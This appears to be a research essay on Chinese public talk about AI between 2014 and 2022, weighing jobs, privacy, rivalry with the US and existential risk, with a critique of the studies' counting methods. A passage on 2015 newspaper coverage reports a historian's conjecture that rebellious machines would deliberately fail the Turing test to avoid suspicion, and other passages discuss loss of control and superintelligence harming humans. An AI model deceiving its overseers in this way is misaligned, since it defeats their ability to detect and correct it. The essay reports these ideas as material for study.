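# Job loss, privacy, the race with the United States and existential risk in Chinese public talk about AI, 2014–2022

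## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) became widespread in China between 2014 and 2022. Officials published AI plans and principles, companies promoted the technology, scholars debated its ethics, and social media users argued about how it would affect their work and personal data. A common claim is that Chinese people and institutions in this period discussed the risks of AI mainly in terms of jobs, privacy and competition with the United States, and hardly ever considered that AI might escape human control or wipe out humanity.

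Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a careful version of this claim in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024). He wrote that concerns about extreme risks stayed at the margins of Chinese technical discussion and policy debate until ChatGPT appeared. He was blunter in an interview with Alex Colville, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), where he said that two years earlier people in China's AI industry and policy circles sometimes raised the subject in private, but it had no place in mainstream policy discussion. Both statements concern scientists and officials, and the common claim extends them to the general public, which requires separate evidence.

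The claim also matters to diplomacy. Kwan Yee Ng recalled on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* that after ChatGPT launched, some influential people described AI development as a zero-sum contest between China and Western countries. They argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them.

### The terms

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk more generally as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He excluded even a conventional world war, because humanity could eventually recover from one. By the same standard, mass unemployment is a grave harm but not an existential risk.

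Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. It could, but need not, end in extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Chinese usage is looser. Li Qiang, the law scholar who wrote Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. He proposed one that covers any system that fails to pursue the goals humans intended or that humans cannot effectively supervise. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn would meet the first half of that definition. A researcher who counts uses of *shikong*, the Chinese word for loss of control, will therefore include references to ordinary malfunctions as well as catastrophes.

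The word *anquan* is even harder to interpret, because it means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan points out that it can refer to extreme risks from AI, protecting computer systems from hackers, or keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. Party leaders spoke for years of making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan reads the phrase in context as referring to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, so it is poor evidence that the leaders feared AI that humans could not control.

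Strong AI, in the Chinese debate, means AI at or above human level across all tasks. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) uses the term to cover both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans in every respect, and superintelligence, which surpasses them in every respect. Translators do not always distinguish strong AI from AGI. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), for example, has "strong AI" in its Chinese title, so a search for only one of the terms can miss relevant texts.

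The last two terms come from research on the media. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects and so suggests what the problem is and who should act. An article about factory robots can present them as a remedy for a shortage of workers, which suggests that the government should perhaps subsidise them, or as a cause of unemployment, which suggests that someone should retrain the workers. Salience is the amount of attention a subject gets compared with others. Researchers usually measure it as a share of texts or survey answers.

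Salience differs from belief, because someone can answer "yes" to a direct question about a risk and never raise the matter again. Zeng and Sun put such a question to 1,032 people in China between May and July 2021, and 68.41% said that strong AI poses an existential risk to humans. The researchers note that strong AI was not yet a widely recognised or discussed concept at the time. Their sample was also not random. They distributed the questionnaire partly through their own WeChat contacts, and more than a quarter of the respondents worked in AI.

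### Where people wrote, and when

Chinese writing about AI appeared in several places, with quite different authors. Party media are news outlets run by the Communist Party or the state, such as the broadcaster CGTN and *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the party's Central Committee. They are good evidence of what the leadership wanted people to read, but not of what readers thought.

WeChat, a messaging app with more than 1.2 billion monthly users in 2020, also lets people and organisations publish articles to subscribers through "public accounts", of which there were about 8.5 million. Despite that reach, specialists wrote most of what appeared there on the ethics of AI. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) classifies opinion articles published up to the end of 2020 by who wrote them. Researchers wrote 47.1%, media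 outlets 18.2%, the technology industry 18%, members of the general public 6.3%, and party media and government-affiliated bodies together 6.1%. The most prolific account belonged to the research arm of Tencent, which owns WeChat.

Zhihu is a question-and-answer site whose users are mostly technology professionals, computer science students or other highly educated people. Mao and Shi-Kupfer assigned 65.3% of the Zhihu answers to the general public, but this category included anyone who gave no profession, so it may well have included some engineers. Weibo, a site for short public posts, has a broader range of users. In *The Absence of ChatGPT’s Presence*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues treat them as regular users, in contrast to members of communities that focus on technology.

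A few people contributed to several of these sources. Zeng Yi co-wrote the 2021 survey, was among the most prolific WeChat authors on AI ethics, and sat on the science ministry's AI governance committee. A survey, a set of WeChat articles and an official document may agree partly because the same people worked on all of them.

All of these places were under some political control. Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe censorship, open propaganda and covert steering by paid commentators, but they also found a wide range of opinion and note that the government sometimes responded to online complaints. Researchers who collect posts years later can find only the ones that survived.

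The period begins in late November 2014, the date of the earliest posts on AI ethics that Mao and Shi-Kupfer found on WeChat and Zhihu. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI in 2018 under the guidance of the computer scientist Gao Wen, and the following year the Ministry of Science and Technology issued principles for "responsible AI". Around 2020, by Sheehan's account, a few prominent scientists began to speak publicly about the dangers of very advanced systems. Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues. In September 2021 the ministry's expert committee published ethical norms in which it called for AI to always remain under human control. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and regulators released rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images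 and recordings made with AI) five days before the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese discussion of extreme risks grew quickly over the next few months, so evidence from 2023 onwards cannot be used in place of evidence about the earlier years.

### Three claims in one

People who repeat the common claim often combine three statements that need different evidence. The first is that existential risk had low salience, which a researcher can check by counting mentions. The second is that jobs, privacy and rivalry with the United States crowded existential risk out, meaning that they reduced the attention it received. This is a causal statement, so testing it requires estimating how much attention existential risk would have received otherwise. The third is that someone suppressed the subject, which requires evidence of an order, a deletion or a writer's fear of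 trouble. Existential risk could have had low salience without either of the other statements being true, perhaps because few people were interested.

A fall in extinction's share of posts about AI cannot show whether other themes crowded it out. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese users publish 1,000 posts about AI in one year, 100 of them about extinction, and 10,000 some years later, 300 of them about extinction. The share has fallen from 10% to 3%, while the number of posts about extinction has tripled. Whether other themes crowded out extinction depends on how many posts about it people would have written in the later year without the 9,700 on other subjects. If they would have written 300 anyway, nothing was crowded out, and the newcomers to the debate simply had other interests. If they would have written 1,000, other themes crowded out 700, but the share would still have fallen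 from 10% to 3%. Shares also have to add up to 100%, so when one theme grows faster than the rest, the combined share of the others falls.

There are still good reasons to suspect that themes compete. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that public attention is close to a zero-sum game, in which one issue rises at the expense of another. An American television newscast of his day had room for 12 to 15 stories, and survey respondents who could name as many important issues as they liked managed four or five on average. He expressed the competition in an equation:

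ΔP = b · Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c · Σ(Nᵢ × P)

ΔP is the change in the share of people who name a given issue as the country's most important problem. M is the amount of recent news about that issue, and Qᵢ is the share of people who were concerned about a rival issue i. M times Qᵢ represents the people who switch from the rival issue to the given issue because of the news. Nᵢ is the amount of news about the rival issue, and P is the earlier share of people concerned about the given issue. Nᵢ times P represents the people who switch away from the given issue. The constants b and c set the strength of each flow.

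Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American news and polls from 1990 and 1991. The federal budget deficit and the Gulf War did take attention from each other, at different moments. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Something similar could have happened in China, where an article about robots taking jobs might have led readers to ask whether machines would one day replace people altogether. Zhu considered such cases exceptions. His later work with Peng on sixty years of the American public agenda supports this view. CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, a notice from Zhu's own research centre, reports that competition prevailed over cooperation and coexistence.

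The rule is less certain to hold online, where space is almost unlimited. Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, examined four months of South Korean news, blogs and tweets after the Sewol ferry disaster of 2014, in which more than 300 people died. They reasoned that if two targets of blame compete, the daily volume of posts about one should fall as the volume about the other rises. They found this pattern for the government and the ferry's owner, on social media as well as in the news. The pattern held in outlets of every political leaning, although many Koreans suspected the government of steering attention towards the owner. Displacement alone therefore does not show that anybody planned it.

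Two results from research on AI itself count against assuming that one concern displaces another. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports that 31.37% of about 150,000 coded Chinese posts on the social impact of AI crossed topical boundaries. A post can discuss both unemployment and extinction, so a researcher who assigns each post to a single topic will create some of the apparent competition between topics. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, participants stayed concerned about present-day problems even after reading dramatic warnings about AI. These experiments tested the reverse of the Chinese question, and in other countries, so they weaken the general assumption of displacement but don't settle the Chinese case.

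### Three explanations and the evidence that could separate them

If talk of existential risk was scarce, one explanation is that the state wanted economic growth from AI, and journalists, companies and scholars took up the state's themes. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe growth and control as the two competing aims of Chinese AI policy since 2017. If official priorities explain the scarcity, the mix of themes should change after major policy announcements, and authors close to the state should write less about extinction than anonymous users do.

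Censorship is another possible explanation. It includes deletion, instructions to the media and self-censorship, in which writers and platforms avoid a subject because they expect trouble. Deleted posts, lists of blocked words and leaked instructions would be direct evidence, but self-censorship leaves no such traces. The best sign of it would be a gap between what people say anonymously or in private and what they publish, and even that is ambiguous. Sheehan remembers private conversations about AI safety, but professionals may have avoided the subject in public because they feared trouble or because they thought it too speculative to put their names to, and his account fits both explanations equally well.

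The public-preference explanation is that people cared more about problems closer to their own lives. If so, existential risk should also come up rarely when anonymous respondents describe their worries in their own words, and in countries where Chinese censors and planners have no control. If Americans or Europeans in the same years also talked mostly about jobs and privacy, less of the pattern in China needs to be explained by Chinese politics.

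Specialists disagree about how independent the Chinese public is. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a state-led system in which citizens may voice concerns within permitted limits but cannot exert pressure of their own. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from MERICS, a German institute for research on China, argues that companies, academics and the public play a real part in shaping the debate, and credits public protest with some changes in regulation. The explanations can also overlap. The 2017 plan's tasks included "opinion guidance", the official term for steering public discussion through promotion, commentary and instructions to media. Where such guidance worked, a survey would record its effect as public preference. The order of events therefore matters, because a preference that people already expressed before 2017 cannot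 be a product of the plan.

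## What three studies of Chinese texts counted

Three studies counted the themes in Chinese writing about AI in the years before ChatGPT. In the largest, researchers used software to sort about 140,000 articles from a party news site and WeChat. In the other two, researchers read a few hundred texts themselves. One covered opinion articles and forum answers, and the other covered academic journal articles. The large study found little except optimism about the economy, while the two smaller ones found plenty of worry, some of it about the future of humanity. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the words the researchers searched for.

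### News sites and public accounts

Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, compared articles about AI from 2015 to 2018 on WeChat public accounts and People's Daily Online, and found them similar. On both platforms, companies and political bodies dominated the discussion, which was mostly about AI's economic potential, strongly positive and short of critical debate. The researchers had expected authors on WeChat to challenge the official view of AI.

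The 140,000 articles were too many to read closely, so the researchers combined their own reading with topic modelling, in which software groups words by the texts they appear in. They used a common version called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA).

LDA uses the number of times each word occurs in each article and ignores word order. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a program first has to split each article into words. Zeng and colleagues then removed the Chinese equivalents of words like "of" and "the", along with very rare words and words that occur in almost every article. This left a count of each remaining word in each article.

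The model assumes that every article is a mixture of topics, and that every topic is a set of probabilities for words. A topic about finance would give high probabilities to "investment" and "shares", and a topic about cars would give them to "driver" and "road". The probability that a word picked at random from article d is the word w is then:

P(w | d) = Σₜ θ(d,t) × φ(t,w)

Here θ(d,t) is the share of topic t in article d, and φ(t,w) is the probability of word w within that topic. If "investment" has a probability of 4% in the finance topic and 0.5% in the car topic, it should make up about 2.95% of the words in an article that is 70% finance and 30% cars (0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 0.5%).

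The software infers the topics from the word counts alone, by finding values of θ and φ that would make those counts likely. One common procedure assigns every word to a topic at random and then goes through all the words repeatedly. On each pass, it tends to move a word to a topic that is already common in the same article and already contains many copies of that word. After enough passes, words that often appear together end up in the same topic.

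Researchers still have to choose how many topics the model should look for. Zeng and colleagues tried eight numbers between 10 and 80, each with seven settings for a parameter that controls whether a typical article mixes many topics or concentrates on a few. For each number of topics, they kept the version with the most coherent topics. Roughly, a topic is coherent if its leading words tend to occur in the same texts.

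In the final stage, the researchers used their judgement to interpret the topics, identify "boilerplate" topics that reflected only general habits of language, and group others into frames. Each article's topic shares add up to 100%, and a frame's share of the article is the sum of the shares of its topics. For example, if an article is 40% about investment, 25% about new products and 5% about ethics, and the first two topics are in an economic frame, the article counts as 65% economic. A frame's share of an outlet's coverage is its average share across all the outlet's articles.

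For People's Daily Online, Zeng and colleagues could not calculate such an average for the socio-ethical frame, because they found no prevalent topic that belonged in it. This is strong evidence that the ethics of AI was not a major theme on the party's news site, but the site may still have mentioned it. Even in a model with 80 topics, the average topic covers 1.25% of the text, equivalent to 1,750 articles in a collection of 140,000 articles of equal length. Topics vary in size, but a subject that comes up in a few dozen articles will rarely get its own topic, and the model will spread those articles across other topics with similar vocabulary. It will also miss a warning about extinction in the last paragraph of an article about investment. A topic model can therefore show that existential risk was not a leading theme, but it is a poor way to measure how rare the subject was.

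The finding about tone has a similar weakness. The researchers divided the number of positive words in an article by the number of negative words plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. An article with 12 positive words and three negative ones would score 3. Because this score measures vocabulary, it cannot distinguish fear for people's jobs from fear for humanity's survival, and an article that describes a danger in calm language can still be scored as positive.

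The similarity between the two outlets is also weaker evidence about public opinion than it may seem. Companies and government agencies were prominent on WeChat too, so the comparison was partly between official views there and official views on a party website. Averaging over articles also gives an unread post the same weight as one with a million readers.

Even so, the study suggests that talk of economic benefits might have helped crowd out existential risk. The main theme of Chinese articles about AI in general was the money and growth it would bring, and worries about jobs and privacy had to compete with that theme too. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a study of German public opinion, lists Zeng and colleagues' paper among several from different countries in which economic topics dominated news about AI, and describes ethics as a niche topic in such coverage.

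### Opinion articles and forum answers

Mao and Shi-Kupfer looked for the critical debate directly by searching WeChat and Zhihu for the phrases "AI ethics" and "AI morality". They found 1,173 posts on WeChat and 1,123 threads on Zhihu. On WeChat they removed duplicates, promotions for books and events, posts without text and purely factual news reports, which left 395 articles. On Zhihu they removed threads with fewer than three answers, and answers that were very short or off the subject. This left 124 threads with three answers each, or 372 answers. Zhihu puts the answer with the most replies or likes at the top, so the sample may favour opinions popular with other users.

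The researchers could not check how the search engines ranked or filtered the results, which could not include posts that censors had already deleted.

The two researchers based their categories on the international literature about AI ethics and coded every text by hand. They recorded who wrote it, the context in which it discussed AI, whether it stressed risks or opportunities, and up to three reasons for that assessment. The limit covered hopes and concerns together, so they left out any beyond the third. They tested the scheme on 20 items from each platform and resolved their disagreements. Each then seems to have coded one platform alone, so some of the difference between WeChat and Zhihu could come from how the two researchers applied the categories.

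Their sample was much less positive about AI than that of Zeng and colleagues. Only 7.1% of the WeChat articles presented AI as generally beneficial, while 27.1% stressed its risks. Another 37.7% described both benefits and risks, and the rest made no assessment. On Zhihu, 38.7% of the answers stressed risks, 35.5% described both and 19.4% were positive.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer sorted the concerns into nine categories and gave percentages for eight of them in their text:

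| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (liability, legal status of AI) | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% (disputed below) |
| Inequality and the digital divide | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Employment | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems nobody can explain ("black boxes") | 5.6% | 2.3% |

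Authors on WeChat often raised privacy but were much less concerned about jobs, while the reverse was true on Zhihu. Concerns for humanity were more common than concerns about employment on WeChat, and at least three times as common as concerns about privacy on Zhihu. Neither platform fits the claim that Chinese people worried mainly about jobs and privacy.

The phrase "at least" is needed because the Zhihu figure for humanity conflicts with the rest of the paper. Mao and Shi-Kupfer call employment, at 11.7%, the second most frequent concern on Zhihu, although it comes first in the table. They also write that Zhihu users put more emphasis on society as a whole, especially the future of humanity, but at 9.1% humanity would rank behind employment, inequality and autonomy. A summary of the paper that Mao published in January 2022 repeats the point about humanity without giving figures.

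The Zhihu total is odd too. The eight WeChat percentages add up to 90.7%, which leaves a plausible 9.3% for the ninth category, but the eight Zhihu percentages add up to only 53.6%. If all nine should add up to 100%, humanity and the ninth category together account for 55.5%, because the other seven account for 44.5%. If employment really was second, with 11.7%, only one of those two can have been larger, and it must have had at least 43.8%. The ninth category may have been by far the largest on Zhihu, although Mao and Shi-Kupfer never discuss it. Or the 9.1% given for humanity may be a misprint, and humanity accounted for nearly half of all the concerns on Zhihu.

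The second possibility fits their description better, and the paper contains other editing errors, such as references to the wrong charts. But Mao and Shi-Kupfer also give percentages for hopes, which add up to 26.4% on Zhihu. If hopes and concerns belong to one total, the Zhihu figures add up to 80%, and replacing 9.1% with 29.1% would bring them to exactly 100%. That assumption fails on WeChat, where the total would be 101.1% even without the ninth category. The correct figure is therefore unresolved. The printed 9.1% is the cautious one to use, though it probably understates how often Zhihu users raised the subject.

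Even a larger figure would not measure talk of extinction, because the category was broad. It included fears that AI might threaten the human race once it surpassed people in intelligence and ability. It also included fears that AI would isolate people from each other, replace human senses and activities, or take the compassion out of nursing and teaching, which is not an existential risk. Some fears about very advanced AI were counted elsewhere. Zhihu users who discussed human autonomy often imagined a self-conscious strong AI that manipulated people, which is close to loss of control.

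The science-fiction fears were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018. Mao and Shi-Kupfer give no yearly counts, so it is hard to tell whether people later wrote fewer such posts or wrote more about other subjects. A shift towards practical subjects after the State Council's 2017 plan would be consistent with official influence, but also with people getting used to AI as more of them met it in apps, banks and hospitals.

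Writers on both platforms drew on foreign ideas. WeChat authors most often cited the "Three Laws of Robotics" from Isaac Asimov's fiction, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. They also frequently cited the European Union's ethics guidelines and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues in detail that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Zhihu users rarely cited research but referred to *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, mostly when they discussed threats to humanity. One user, however, said in 2014 that he was not afraid, and argued that civilisation would probably have to move from carbon-based to silicon-based life to survive in space.

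Mao and Shi-Kupfer coded the context of each discussion separately from the concerns expressed in it. Nearly half of the WeChat discussions (45.1%) and about two thirds of those on Zhihu (65.3%) were general or philosophical, on questions such as whether a machine can tell right from wrong. Work was the context of 16.4% of the Zhihu discussions, more than any other specific field, but of only 4% on WeChat, where the most common field was healthcare (11.6%). On Zhihu, work was more common as a context than as a concern, probably because many users also wrote hopefully about machines taking over tedious tasks. On WeChat, employment was more common as a concern (8%) than as a context, which suggests that writers often mentioned jobs only in passing.

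The platforms also differed on who should act. Among the recommendations on WeChat, 31.2% called for laws, regulations or standards, and 4.8% asked individuals or humankind in general to adapt. On Zhihu the figures were 15.1% and 28.3%, but these are based on few texts, since only 14.2% of the answers, or about 53, recommended anything.

### Articles in academic journals

Academics wrote nearly half of the WeChat articles, and their journals show what they wrote for other scholars. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Junhua Zhu (2022) reviewed articles from leading Chinese journals in the social sciences and humanities. (Junhua Zhu, of the University of Turku, is not the Zhu who modelled competition between news issues.) Zhu searched for the Chinese term for "AI ethics" in articles from 2011 to 2020, but most of the results were from 2020. Of the 328 articles found, 289 were from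 that year, 36 were from 2019 and three were older. Zhu excluded 66 as irrelevant, which left 262.

The same database search returned 328 articles in both January and March 2021, 332 that July and many more by January 2022. A member of the database's staff explained that journals sometimes submit articles late. Zhu therefore makes claims only about the 262 articles, not about Chinese scholarship as a whole.

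Zhu read the articles line by line and marked each passage that raised an ethical issue, which produced 745 codes. Privacy had the most with 99, followed by equality with 95 and threats to human agency with 88. Responsibility had 58, security 50, freedom 49, autonomy 42 and unemployment 41. Legality and transparency had the fewest among the named issues, with 39 and 37.

Zhu's wording leaves it unclear whether these numbers count articles or codes. Zhu describes privacy as the most discussed issue "among 262 samples", which suggests articles, but describes the security figure as made up of codes. The 88 for threats to human agency would be 33.6% of the articles but only 11.8% of the codes. One article could have several codes for the same issue, so the number of articles can't exceed the number of codes. The share of articles that discussed human agency is therefore at most 33.6%, and the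 limits for privacy and unemployment are 37.8% and 15.6%. The ten named issues add up to 598, so the remaining 147 codes must belong to other, smaller subjects.

"Human agency" was as mixed a category as "humanity" in the social media study. It covered what happens if AI reaches a singularity (the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding), whether a person may marry an AI, and whether artificial general intelligence should count as a moral agent. The most common real-life example in the articles was AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which Zhu counted 28 times. It prompted writers to ask what would be left for humans to do, which is a different concern from human extinction.

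Zhu divides the scholars into two groups. One wrote about regulating existing algorithms and shared most of its concerns with scholars abroad. The other wrote about more futuristic AI, including superintelligence, and disagreed about what to fear. Some of its members insisted that human interests must come first. Others argued that Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thought does not put humans at the centre of the world, so Chinese people have less reason to fear an AI that is a moral agent. Zeng Yi, for example, called for "optimising symbiosis" between humans and AI and said that humans would have to change too. Such authors take very advanced AI seriously without treating it as a threat to survival, but a count of issues does not distinguish them from authors who do see it as a threat.

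The counts also do not measure how directly scholars criticised anyone. Scholars' examples came mostly from foreign companies. Google appears 41 times and Facebook 32 times, against eight for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and five for the search company Baidu. They said little about systems that the Chinese government had introduced. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found the same pattern on WeChat, where most examples of biased AI were foreign. Zhu leaves open whether scholars avoid domestic cases to stay out of controversy or journals reject such articles. In either case, the high count for privacy shows that scholars could discuss the subject, but it is much weaker evidence of how far their criticism could go.

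Only seven of the 262 articles had an author with a background in the natural or technical sciences, so the sample misses papers like the one Gao Wen co-wrote in 2021 on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and any similar earlier work. A review of technical journals might have found more or less discussion of loss of control.

### How the search term shapes the answer

One likely reason the two earlier studies disagree is that they searched for different things. One collected articles about AI, while the other collected articles about the ethics of AI and then removed news reports, which would have contained much of the business news. Zhu suggested instead that the researchers had used different platforms and that the debate on AI ethics had grown rapidly since the period Zeng and colleagues covered. Neither reason is sufficient, because both teams studied WeChat through the same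 search engine, Sogou, and their periods overlapped by four years. Timing may still have contributed, since WeChat saw a surge of academic papers on AI in medicine in 2020.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose Chinese authors publish 100,000 articles about AI, and 1,000 of them contain the phrase "AI ethics". Fears for humanity appear in 200 of those 1,000 and in 198 of the other 99,000. A researcher who samples all the articles will correctly find such fears in about 0.4% of them, while one who samples only those containing "AI ethics" will correctly find them in 20%.

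The relation between the two results follows from the definition of conditional probability:

share in the sample = share among all articles × P(term | theme) ÷ P(term)

P(term | theme) is the probability that an article on the theme contains the search term, and P(term) is the probability that any article does. In the example, about half of the articles that express fears for humanity contain "AI ethics" (200 of 398), compared with 1% of all articles, so the theme's share of the search results is about 50 times its share of all articles. The search also misses the other half of the articles that express these fears.

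The multiplier differs from theme to theme. Philosophers use the word "ethics", so searching for it turns up texts about the nature of consciousness or the moral status of machines. Driverless cars were the second most common specific context on WeChat partly because writers like to introduce AI ethics with the "trolley problem", a thought experiment about whom a vehicle should hit if it cannot avoid everybody. A worker who complains that a robot has replaced her on the assembly line, or a resident who objects to a face scanner at the gate of his housing estate, doesn't need the word. Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledge that they missed discussions in which people wrote about "facial recognition" or "content recommendation algorithms" instead of AI. The 2.9% for privacy on Zhihu may therefore depend as much on the search terms as on how often users discussed privacy. Zhu adds that Chinese scholars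 often write "governance" where others would write "ethics", and that the search for "ethics" missed some of their articles.

A search for "AI" alone has the opposite bias. Companies use the term in announcements of phones, loans and share offerings, and officials use it in reports on local industry. Including these texts reduces every ethical theme's share of the sample, however important the theme is to the people who write about it.

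Research on English-language news shows a similar effect. Chuan and colleagues studied American newspaper articles about AI in 2019, and their paper was one of those in which economic topics dominated. In 2020 they selected articles about the ethical issues of AI from a range of English-language outlets. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* reports that the most common subjects in these articles were bias in data, privacy and transparency.

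On Chinese social media, "AI" doesn't always mean artificial intelligence, because it is also the Latin spelling of *ai* (爱), the Chinese word for love. *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* searched the 2017 posts of 16 million Weibo users for messages that contained both an AI keyword and a medical one. It found 4,515 and discarded 2,000 of them, mainly because of this ambiguity. This required checking every post by hand, which would be impractical for a collection of 140,000 articles. The problem is probably smaller in long WeChat articles than in short posts, but an estimate of AI's share of Chinese social media based on a simple keyword search could be badly wrong.

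Percentages from the three studies should therefore not go into one ranking, but some conclusions still hold. A search for "AI ethics" favours philosophical themes, yet concerns for humanity ranked below privacy and bias on WeChat, and threats to human agency ranked below privacy and equality in the journals. This suggests that the distant future was a familiar worry among educated writers but probably not the main one. In both places it ranked above unemployment, which the common claim puts near the top. Zhihu users paid much more attention to jobs, and perhaps even more to humanity's future. The claim that existential risk had a very low profile fits People's Daily Online best, although jobs and privacy also got little attention there.

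Competition with the United States hardly appears in any of these counts. It is not among the eight concerns that Mao and Shi-Kupfer discuss. In Zhu's review, the closest subject is national security, which covers arms races, war and hostile propaganda and accounts for fewer than 25 of the 745 codes. An author who wants China to overtake the United States in AI would probably not call that an ethical issue, so these two studies would have missed most such writing. The studies could also have missed writing about existential risk, because none of the three teams searched for it by name, or for "strong AI" or "loss of control".

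## How much talk of extinction and loss of control there was

Chinese people wrote and talked about extinction and loss of control throughout the period. The subject came up in daily newspapers, popular WeChat articles, philosophy journals and a computer science magazine. There seem to be no counts of these texts and hardly any readership figures. Individual examples can show that the subject was familiar and that people could publish on it, but not how much of the public debate it made up. The best numbers come from the survey that Zeng Yi and Kang Sun ran in 2021, which measured what people believed rather than what they talked about.

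### Popular articles

In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay on superintelligence. A Chinese translation appeared in February and spread widely on WeChat, billed in its title as the strongest case for the "singularity". Urban compared the first superintelligence to an almighty god arriving on Earth, and wrote that people would care only about whether the god was kind.

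William Wang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, rebutted the essay in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"; Wang, 2015), published in a magazine for Chinese computer scientists. He described the essay's success and reported that many readers wondered whether AI would soon leave humans with nothing to do but wait to die. He answered that there was no need at all to worry, because speech recognition still failed with children, old people and strong accents, and machine translation from Chinese into English was mediocre. He ended with a colleague's joke that the robots would run out of battery in 20 minutes.

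Wang's description of the AI of 2015 was fair, but it did not answer an argument about much more capable machines. He devoted about half the article to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions Urban had used, and to the expensive health supplements Kurzweil sold. He gave no readership figure for the translation, but he would have had little reason to write a four-page rebuttal of an essay few people had read.

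Newspapers took up the subject in the same year. In April 2015 *Wenhui Bao*, a state-owned Shanghai daily, published an article by Liu Liyuan under the headline question of whether AI was humanity's "terminator". A science journal reprinted it for that year's World Robot Conference as Liu (2015), *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?"). The reprint divides worries about AI into three levels, and does not list jobs, privacy or the United States among them. The first is that people might misuse the technology or suffer from its defects. The second is that they might hand over so many decisions to computers that their own lives lose meaning. The third, which Liu called the most frightening, is that AI might turn bad and deliberately harm humans.

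Liu's most worried source was Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Jiang said that any loss of human control would come when machines reached human level and would be complete once they surpassed it. He also suggested that machines planning a rebellion would agree to fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, to avoid suspicion. Li Jie, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, objected that software does not think for itself and that people always write it. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student, thought it could take a century or more to understand the brain well enough to copy it, but warned that nobody could control what values a machine would form from human knowledge.

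Google's AlphaGo revived the argument when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* (2016) ("Human–Machine Match Rekindles Debate about AI"), a report in the journal that had reprinted Liu's article, described growing worry that AI would completely defeat human intelligence. This worry is not the same as a fear of extinction.

Much of the popular material came from abroad. In June 2018 the WeChat account News Lab began a series to help Chinese readers with English journalism, and the first instalment covered an American magazine article on how frightened people should be of AI. In *手把手带你读一篇《纽约客》谈人工智能的文章* ("A Step-by-Step Guide to a *New Yorker* Article on AI"), Chen (2018) told readers with only half a minute that the American writer thought AI was powerful enough to frighten us. Some people blamed films for the fear, and Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University,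 argued in *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of Interpretation") that science fiction had caused unnecessary panic about AI. Together with the foreign books and films that Mao and Shi-Kupfer found in WeChat articles and Zhihu answers, these examples suggest that educated Chinese readers met much the same arguments as readers in the West.

### Stephen Hawking's speech in Beijing

The most prominent warning of this kind in China came from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing by video on 27 April 2017. In *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's Latest Speech"), Hawking (2017) said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He repeated his earlier statement that the development of full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

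Hawking divided the dangers into short-term and long-term ones. His short-term concerns were self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs. In the long term, he feared that people would lose control of AI because of superintelligences that did not act as humans wished. The Chinese translation used *shikong* for this loss of control, so here the word had its catastrophic meaning. The translation was also more alarming than the original in one place. Hawking said in English that AI might help humans, sideline them or "conceivably" destroy them, but the translator rendered "conceivably" as *hen keneng*, which means "very possibly" or "probably".

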